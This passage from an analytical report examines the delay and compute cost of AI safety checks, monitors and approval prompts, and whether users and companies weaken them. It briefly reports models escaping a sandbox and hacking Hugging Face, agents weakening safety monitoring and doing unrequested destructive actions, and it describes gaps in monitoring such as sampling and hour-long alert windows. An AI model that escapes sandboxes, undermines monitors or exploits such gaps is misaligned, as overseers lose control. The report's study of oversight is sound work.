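Streaming checks avoid part of this wait by checking the text as the model writes it. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful-text detector that reads the main model's activations and releases each token only after checking it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the detector increased the time for a 1,024-token answer from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds (12.36%, or 2.33 milliseconds per token) and the time to the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds. If the guardrail waited for the whole answer, the user would see nothing for more than 19 seconds.

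Wei and colleagues ran the main model and the check one after the other. The main model needed about 19 milliseconds per token, so checking each token while the model computed the next could in principle remove most of the delay, though it would not reduce the amount of computation.

Harmful text can reach the user even when every token is checked before release. In one test, a user asked for mockery of someone's weight in polite-sounding language. ADTGuard's risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated and passed the alarm threshold at token 105. The software withheld six further suggestions, but the user had already received four, because the score was still below the threshold when their tokens were checked.

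This problem is smaller for tool calls than for text. Mockery can hurt a reader before the sentence is finished, but software runs a tool call only once the call is complete. A streaming check could follow the call as the agent writes it and reach a verdict almost as soon as it ends. Wei and colleagues tested only text, so the accuracy of such a check on tool calls is unknown.

Checking actions after they happen adds no delay, and an operator can run the checks on otherwise idle hardware. The operator can also check only a sample. Checking one action in ten cuts the computing by 90% but misses 90% of violations that happen only once. If an agent repeats a violation 20 times, the chance of catching it at least once is 88%.

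Some ethical questions can only be answered by looking back over many decisions. A few hundred decisions may show whether a hiring agent treats men and women equally, but a single rejection rarely does. For such norms, a delayed check over many cases is better than a fast check of each one. The company can then correct the agent and reconsider the applicants if the jobs are still open.

A late verdict can't reverse an action that is already final, as in the attacks that AgentSentinel stopped only after the damage was done.

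### Matching the check to the action

The choice of check therefore depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action and how long the action can wait.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | How long can it wait? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching public information | Nothing to undo | Not important | Allow-list, or a parallel check |
| Editing a file under version control | Yes | Not important | Review before the change takes effect elsewhere |
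| Replying to a customer | Only partly | About a tenth of a second | Probe or one-token verdict, with doubtful cases passed on |
| Paying, publishing or deleting shared data | Often not | Seconds to hours | Full check with reasoning, or a person's approval |
| Steering or braking a vehicle | No | Milliseconds | Precomputed shield or safety filter |

Thorough checks of irreversible actions needn't add much delay overall, because such actions are often rare. If 2% of an agent's actions are irreversible and each of those gets a 5-second check, the checks add an average of 0.1 seconds per action.

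For these actions, an operator could also reverse the cascade's rule and block an action if either check flags it. Both checks would then have to run every time, and the false alarm rate would be at least as high as the stricter check's. But a violation would get through only if both checks missed it. With auto mode's two stages, this rule would miss at most 6.6% of cases like the 52 real ones, instead of 17%, and would wrongly block at least 8.5% of acceptable actions. If it applied to only 2% of actions, and the false alarm rate stayed close to 8.5%, it would wrongly block about one in 600 of all actions.

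Someone still has to sort the actions in advance, and the same command can belong in different rows. Deleting a folder, for example, is reversible only if a recent backup exists. An operator can sometimes move an action to a safer row by changing the system around it. Holding outgoing emails for one minute can give even a slow check time to finish while the agent carries on with its next task.

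## Do users switch checks off when the checks slow them down?

Coding agents offer the best evidence on this question, because users can choose how strictly their agent's actions are checked and companies record those choices. In the strictest common setting, the agent waits for the user's approval before running a command. Many users stop reading these requests or turn them off. But approval requests interrupt the user's work and can go unanswered for hours, so this behaviour is weak evidence of how users would react to an automated check that takes half a second. The figures also concern security and accidental damage, such as deleted files, rather than ethical norms.

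### What Claude Code users do with approval requests

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs most shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. In March, Anthropic reported 93%.

Users can also choose to see fewer requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which runs almost everything without asking, and 62% of users have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that allows certain shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules are broad. 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the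 first, because a Python program, for example, can delete files or start other commands.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if only one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a user may reject a plan just to improve it.

The other figures also combine different kinds of behaviour. The 62% includes both people who once chose "don't ask again" for a harmless command and people who always work in bypass mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent can do less damage. Some of the 25% may be following that advice.

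The security company UpGuard (2026) found similar habits in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. It found that 14.5% let the agent run any Python program and 22.2% let it delete files without asking, while only 1.1% forbade anything. The Python share is lower than Anthropic's figures suggest, but UpGuard counted project files rather than users and published its analysis in January. Claude Code offers to add a rule when a user keeps approving similar commands, so some of the broad rules probably began as suggestions that tired users accepted.

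### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

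The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the automated check described in the previous section, blocked 937 of the same set of commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so a system that required both approvals would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests accumulate. Anthropic's article doesn't specify whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so part of the fall could have another cause. For example, testers who reached 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. None of the testers had their own files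 at risk, and a developer might check more carefully if a command could delete a week's work.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven excessive ones.

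| | Person approves everything | Model passes on some actions |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 |
| Time spent on requests | 142 s | 120 s |

The model cut the number of requests by 44% but the time people spent on them by only 16%, because people spent longer on each remaining request. They didn't block more as a result, although with 34 and 44 people in the two groups, the difference in blocking could easily be due to chance.

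Both groups blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably because their task was easier. More than a third of the actions were excessive, each request described the action in plain language, and nobody had to answer more than 18 requests. By contrast, a developer may see hundreds of shell commands before a dangerous one appears.

Participants in a third group could switch requests off in advance by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. So people don't always switch off a check when they can, though these participants chose before they had answered any requests. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked them about, so keeping the check on didn't ensure that they used it carefully.

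### Approval fatigue outside Anthropic's data

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. But about three-quarters of respondents looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission.

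Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully. This is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in the tester study, even allowing for the different people and conditions. Some respondents probably overestimate how carefully they read.

Developers who review code carefully also approve agents' actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). Heavy users might both hear of more problems and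 approve more actions, but the association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning developers about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Some users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent for trouble. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

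OpenAI describes the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area with no network access, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, or write approval rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with the word "python". One settings file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with all checks off.

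Sandboxes can remove most permission requests while still restricting what the agent can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. In an illustrative set of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. With Auto-review, a separate agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three.

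Dropping checks has led to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and requests that didn't make the consequences clear contributed to 31. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in manual and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions.

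These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in at least 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and at least 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would do slightly worse if only flagged sessions were counted. Anthropic's article doesn't give the real flagging rates.

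Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Such sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm, whether a person or auto mode checks the actions. The comparison therefore supports auto mode less strongly than the tester study, where the commands were the same for both.

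### A free check as the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. A week earlier, it had stopped charging users on those plans for the tokens the classifier uses. According to the web page *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the charge ended for business customers and users of cloud platforms on September 19. In recent versions, terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default.

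The new default mostly applies to people who had never chosen a mode. Those who had set a different one may see a one-time offer to switch, so a user who had made bypass mode the default can keep it. The change affects users with broad standing rules more, because auto mode ignores those rules.

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned of a possible "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". Bypass mode avoided this, so it was the cheapest option as well as the fastest. Users paid for every check but benefited only in the rare cases when one prevented damage. Even a small extra cost can matter to people working close to a usage limit, and only 9% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said cost and usage limits didn't affect how they used agents.

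There is little direct evidence that people switch off checks because of their overhead. In an OpenAI forum thread, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user asked whether Auto-review could be disabled because it accounted for a surprisingly large share of the team's usage. Someone replied that the user could go back to manual approval or loosen the policies. This is only one case, and no one in the thread said what the team did.

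Without the charge, switching the check off saves a user time but no money. Anthropic now pays for every check, which gives it a reason to make the classifier cheaper. It could do that through better engineering or less thorough checks, and users would have trouble telling which it had done. But Anthropic also benefits from a classifier that people trust. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which makes the product more useful. The new default and the end of the charge came so close together that it would be hard to separate their effects in later usage figures.

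### Would half a second have the same effect?

OpenAI seems to think that delay alone can lead users to bypass a check. In a post about its code-review agent, it writes that a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed", and says it accepted a somewhat higher miss rate to avoid this. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI groups delay with false alarms and inconvenience, and doesn't specify how much delay would make users bypass a system.

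In Yan's study, a person needed about 8 seconds per request. To compare human and automated checks, the table applies that time and two possible automated delays to all 720 Codex actions.

| Check | Time per action | Total wait | Attention needed from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who answers at once | 8 s | 96 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Automated check | 500 ms | 6 minutes | None |
| Fast automated check | 50 ms | 36 seconds | None |

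Users take much longer to answer an approval request when they have gone home. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. In manual mode, a request at 10:05 could have stopped it for the rest of the night. That wait would be about as long as 50,000 automated checks of half a second each. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the programmer Willison calls running an agent without approval requests "a different product". People who work this way may choose bypass mode mainly because it lets them leave the agent unattended, which an automated check also allows.

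Some users accept the delays that automated checks add. Before auto mode existed, the same Nuro engineer had begun building a substitute, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At OpenAI, Auto-review accounts for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app, although Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it is slower than Full Access. But these users may have had little choice. Nuro considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow, and OpenAI's employees have more reason than most to use a check that their company sells.

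Longer delays from automated checks could still lead users to switch them off. AgentSentinel made programming tasks take more than four times as long, which a user watching the screen would notice. To find out how long a delay users will tolerate, a company could randomly assign them delays of 50 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds or 5 seconds on the same automated check, with the same verdicts and price, and record how many switch it off. The studies of approval requests can't answer this because they vary how often a person has to decide, not how long an automated check takes.

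## Do companies and developers weaken checks to save compute and time?

Companies decide whether a product has a check when they design and configure it, before any user can switch the check off. OpenAI has said it runs its most thorough safety model on only part of its content because of the time and compute the model needs, and cloud providers offer faster filter modes that can let harmful text through. But surveys of builders don't identify cost or delay as a reason for having no guardrail, and in 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring at considerable expense. Nearly all of this evidence concerns security, harmful content and misbehaving agents, so it may not apply to ethical evaluators.

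### Decisions that companies explain by cost or delay

OpenAI screens some of its content with an internal model called Safety Reasoner. The model reads a written policy together with the content, reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI announced public models that work the same way and acknowledged that such models can take too much time and compute to run easily on all content.

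OpenAI therefore limits what Safety Reasoner checks. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the relevant content. In some circumstances, Safety Reasoner also runs asynchronously, so users don't wait for it. OpenAI then intervenes afterwards if Safety Reasoner detects something unsafe.

This is the clearest case of a company restricting a check to save compute and time. OpenAI sets the small classifiers to catch as much relevant content as possible, but it doesn't publish how much they miss, so how much protection it gives up is unknown. It has another reason to use small classifiers, because those trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

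OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the large general model gpt-5-thinking with two public safeguard models. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking had an F1 score of 81.0, while the safeguard models scored 79.3 and 79.9. OpenAI still expects the safeguard models to be preferable for this kind of task because they are smaller. On a harder internal test, where an answer counts only if it is right under several policies at once, the safeguard models did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking.

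AgentGuard, a small software project that shares its name with the coding-agent study cited earlier, documents a similar decision with numbers. The software screens messages between agents for security problems, using written rules and a trained classifier. According to AgentGuard's *Latency and deployment modes*, the developers wanted 95% of checks to finish within 15 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the classifier needed 2 to 3 seconds to reach that mark, or 130 to 200 times as long. (Another part of the same page puts it at about 1 second.)

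For systems with many messages, the developers recommend using the rules alone, running the classifier on a graphics chip, or delivering messages first and quarantining the risky ones later. They also suggest checking only some exchanges, such as tool results and messages from agents that deal with outsiders, but an agent hijacked inside the system could then send harmful messages to the others without the classifier checking them. If 20 agents all write to each other, a single round produces 380 messages. A classifier averaging one second per message would take more than six minutes to check them, so most operators would have to adopt some measure like these. The documentation doesn't record how many users follow the advice.

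As described in earlier sections, Uber accepted more missed attacks partly to keep each check under 100 milliseconds, and OpenAI accepted a somewhat higher miss rate in its code reviewer so that people would keep using it.

### What the software does by default

A default setting shows what a vendor expects most customers to want, and customers who never change it get that level of protection. The table uses the documentation for three products: OpenAI's agent-building software (OpenAI's *Guardrails*), OpenAI models on the Azure cloud (Microsoft's *Content streaming*), and Amazon's Bedrock service (AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*).

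| Product | Default | Alternative | Risk of the faster setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent software (input checks) | Check runs alongside the agent | Agent waits for the check | Agent may spend tokens or run tools before the verdict |
| Azure (model output) | Text waits for the check | Text goes out at once | Users may see harmful text before the filter stops it |
| Amazon Bedrock (model output) | Text waits for the check | Text goes out at once | Users may see inappropriate text, and the service can't mask sensitive data |

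Azure and Bedrock use the safer setting by default and let customers choose the faster one. OpenAI's input checks default to the faster setting, which runs the check in parallel with the agent. Its documentation recommends making the agent wait for the check if developers "prefer safety and cost over latency". Waiting adds delay but saves money, because the agent doesn't spend tokens on requests that the check refuses. The saving is small when blocks are rare. If the check blocks one request in a hundred and requests are of similar size, running it in parallel wastes at most about 1% of the agent's compute, while waiting delays all hundred requests.

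OpenAI's software lets developers attach a check to each tool they write, and the check runs on every call to that tool. But the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and changing files don't pass through these checks. Those tools can do a lot of damage, so a developer who relied on tool checks alone could leave the riskiest actions unscreened. The documentation doesn't attribute this gap to cost or give any other reason for it.

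Microsoft recommends Azure's default for uses such as customer chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. In the asynchronous mode, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the harmful text, so a reader might see a harmful paragraph before the application removes it. The delay could do more damage with an agent, because many shell commands are far shorter than 1,000 characters. If the application ran commands as soon as they arrived, a harmful one could finish before the warning came.

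The attraction of this mode is speed. When Microsoft announced it in 2023, it promised "significant latency improvements" for streamed text. Azure charges for the text generated before a block in both modes, so switching doesn't avoid that charge. Switching may even create a financial risk, since Microsoft warns that its copyright commitment to customers might not cover protected material that the filter flags late.

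At least a few developers have switched Azure's output filter from the default to the asynchronous mode because the default was slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a web-development toolkit, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in large chunks, and it lists this switch among the solutions users have reported. This is the most direct evidence that delay leads developers to weaken a check, but a help page isn't enough to tell how common the practice is.

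Azure's guardrails add modest delays. Microsoft estimates that a guardrail adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each of the four points where it can run: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. An agent that makes 20 tool calls would pass through 42 checks, which would add 2.1 to 4.2 seconds, or 3.5% to 7% of a one-minute task. The checks on tool calls and responses are still in preview, so a developer who doesn't use them may just be waiting for a finished version.

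Charges can grow faster than delays if an agent repeatedly sends the same text for checking. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* warns that coding agents repeatedly submit their context, and that a poor configuration can raise costs, slow the agent down or make the service throttle its requests. Suppose each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's history. Checking the whole history at every step means reading 210,000 tokens in total. Checking only the new text could reduce that by about 90%, to 20,000 tokens, but it would miss harm that appears only when several steps are read together.

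Some software skips part of the screening by default. Kong sells a gateway, which is software that passes requests between applications and models. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the gateway sends only the input to Amazon's guardrail unless the operator asks for the output to be checked too. An operator who wants the output checked must decide how much text to collect before each check. Checking a 1,000-token answer 50 tokens at a time takes 20 calls to the guardrail. Checking it 250 tokens at a time takes only four, but the verdict on the first sentence comes later. Kong's default reduces the number of calls, but Kong may have chosen it for another reason.

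### What builders report

Most agent developers seem able to tolerate the delay from a typical check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described agents in production or pilots. Of the 53 who answered a question about response times, 66% could accept minutes or longer. Many of these agents work in the background on tasks that would take a person much longer, such as preparing requests for insurance approval. Ten half-second checks would add about 4% to a two-minute task.

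Fewer than 30 respondents answered a separate question about whether latency hindered deployment. About 15% considered latency a critical problem, and 59% found their agent slower than they would like but good enough to deploy. These figures would exclude slow agents that never reached deployment, although Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they included experimental systems.

Money was also a minor concern for many teams. Those that chose the most powerful models told interviewers that running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the agents saved. But some teams with large volumes of work used open models because commercial ones would have cost too much.

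These answers concern the speed and cost of the whole agent, so they can't show whether anyone left out a guardrail to save either, but they suggest where that might happen. Five of the 20 teams needed responses in real time, and the two that built voice agents were still working to match the pace of human conversation. A half-second check would cause a noticeable pause in a voice conversation. Teams also commonly limit the number of steps or model calls to keep agents fast. If such a limit covers every model call, each check by an LLM judge takes up a call that the agent could have used for its task.

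The teams put the quality of results before security, but they still restricted their agents. Six gave agents read-only access, and three ran them in sandboxes or simulated environments. Such restrictions take little computing at runtime and remove the need for some checks, so a missing guardrail doesn't always mean weak protection. These restrictions are less useful for enforcing ethical norms. An agent with read-only access can still recommend that a company reject a job applicant for a discriminatory reason, and a busy manager may approve it.

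*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no documented guardrails for nine of them. The index relied on public information and letters to the developers, without testing the agents, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Some of the nine may therefore have guardrails that nobody has described in public. The index also doesn't give reasons for any that are missing.

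In the index, companies that sell agents to consumers typically build the guardrails in. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules, so the business has to choose the checks and accept the delay they add. Seven of the 13 business platforms described options for guardrails but no sandbox or other containment. On one such platform, HubSpot's Breeze, a person must approve actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval.

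Companies that sell guardrails often claim that customers switch off slow ones. Vendors that run their guardrails as cloud services could support this claim with data, because they can see when customers disable a check and how long it had been taking. Without such data, the claim is mainly a sales argument for faster products.

### When OpenAI spent more

OpenAI has also chosen to devote a lot of compute to checks. In its 2025 announcement, it reported that safety reasoning had taken up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. It often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The usual share may therefore be much lower than this 16% peak.

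In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If safety reasoning takes 16% of all compute, it adds 19% to the other 84%, so the two overheads are about the same size when measured the same way.

Before the change, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use of its frontier models and on the reinforcement-learning runs that train them. It didn't cover every training run or every use of a model with tools. OpenAI says it considered the monitored work the most dangerous because it combined capable models with access to tools and sensitive systems. OpenAI doesn't give cost as a reason, but it may have contributed, since a company that could monitor everything for free would have little need to rank its work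 by risk.

The new system covers all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers all inference with tools. Detectors read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions and reasoning.

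OpenAI accepted research delays as well as the computing bill. It paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Two events had made the safeguards more urgent. In July, models OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and models. In early August, tests suggested that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

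The monitoring still lets agents act before anyone has reviewed the alarm. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could take 960 steps in that hour at 3.75 seconds per step, the speed measured for one computer-use agent. Sandboxes and network controls have to limit the damage in the meantime.

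The expansion's total cost to OpenAI is unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. The overhead would be 2% of all inference compute if OpenAI monitored a tenth of its inference, and 10% if it monitored half.

In September OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage. A company that cared only about saving compute wouldn't have expanded the monitoring. However, all these figures come from OpenAI itself, and the 2026 expansion followed a serious incident that attracted public attention. The episode shows that a company will spend more on checks when it believes the danger has grown. It is weaker evidence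 of what companies do when the expense continues and nothing seems to go wrong.

Companies can also make checks use less compute without reducing coverage, as Anthropic did when it cut the overhead of its Constitutional Classifiers to about 1%. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, but it didn't attribute either case to saving compute or time.

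### Other reasons for weakening a check

False alarms are probably the strongest rival explanation. On Microsoft's support forum, Varshney (2025), a moderator from Microsoft's external staff, told a customer that Azure's default filters sometimes block legitimate input, and suggested creating a custom filter with different severity levels. Din (2026), a user of the forum, advised another customer to disable Azure's detection of jailbreaks and prompt injections because it was "notorious for over-triggering". Neither answer mentions delay. Two forum posts are as weak a sample as the help page about slow streaming, but tests also support this explanation. Llama Guard 4 blocked 72% of a programming agent's tool calls, so an operator would have had to remove it even if it had been free and instant.

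False alarms can also look like a speed problem, because the user sees only that the task takes longer. A developer who complains that a guardrail is slow may need a more accurate one. Some developers in this position would still choose "too slow" in a survey that offered "too many false alarms" as a separate answer.

Developers may also weaken checks because setting them up and maintaining them takes work. AgentGuard runs without its trained classifier unless someone adds the model file, and the faster version requires a graphics chip with matching software. A developer who skips these steps gets only the rules, and may never have measured a delay.

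OpenAI sometimes accepts extra compute and delay to make a safety check easier to update. Training an ordinary classifier requires thousands of labelled examples, and the company has to retrain it when a policy changes. Safety Reasoner reads the policy each time it runs, so it can apply a revised policy sooner. Other operators may find the same tradeoff worthwhile for ethical norms, which vary between workplaces and change over time.

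Many builders may also feel little demand for ethical checks. Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank five kinds of challenge. Of the 29 respondents, about 38% put technical performance first, which includes reliability and speed. Only one person (3%) put transparency and governance first, which includes bias and unfair outcomes. Pan and colleagues point out that a low rank doesn't mean a problem is unimportant or solved. But if few customers ask for a fairness check, making it ten times faster may not persuade many builders to add one.

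### How to find out whether cost is the cause

Faster hardware will provide a rough test of whether delay keeps developers from adding checks. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that their planned chip would return a guardrail's result in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as the Nvidia B300. If delay is the obstacle, many developers should add checks once such chips are available. But new hardware would probably change prices too, and they also trained their own guardrail model for the chip, so its false alarm rate would differ. An increase in checks could therefore be due to any of these changes.

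A cloud provider could run an experiment to separate the effects of delay and price on whether customers weaken checks. If it had developed a faster version of its guardrail that gives the same verdicts, it could offer that version first to a randomly chosen half of its customers. It could also give a discount on checks to a random half of each group. No customer would get worse service than before.

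| | Normal price | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Faster version | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Over the next few months, the provider would count how many customers in each group switched to asynchronous mode, removed a check or added one. Comparing the rows would show the effect of delay, and comparing the columns would show the effect of price. False alarms couldn't explain either difference, because the verdicts would be the same in all four groups. If 15% of customers normally weakened their checks and the faster version reduced this to 10%, the provider would need about 700 customers at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

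The experiment would work best with agents that make many tool calls or talk to customers in real time, since delays are most noticeable with them. The provider should also measure how much harmful output reaches users and how many harmful actions agents carry out. Some customers who drop a check may have replaced it with read-only access or a sandbox, so their agents may be no more dangerous than before.
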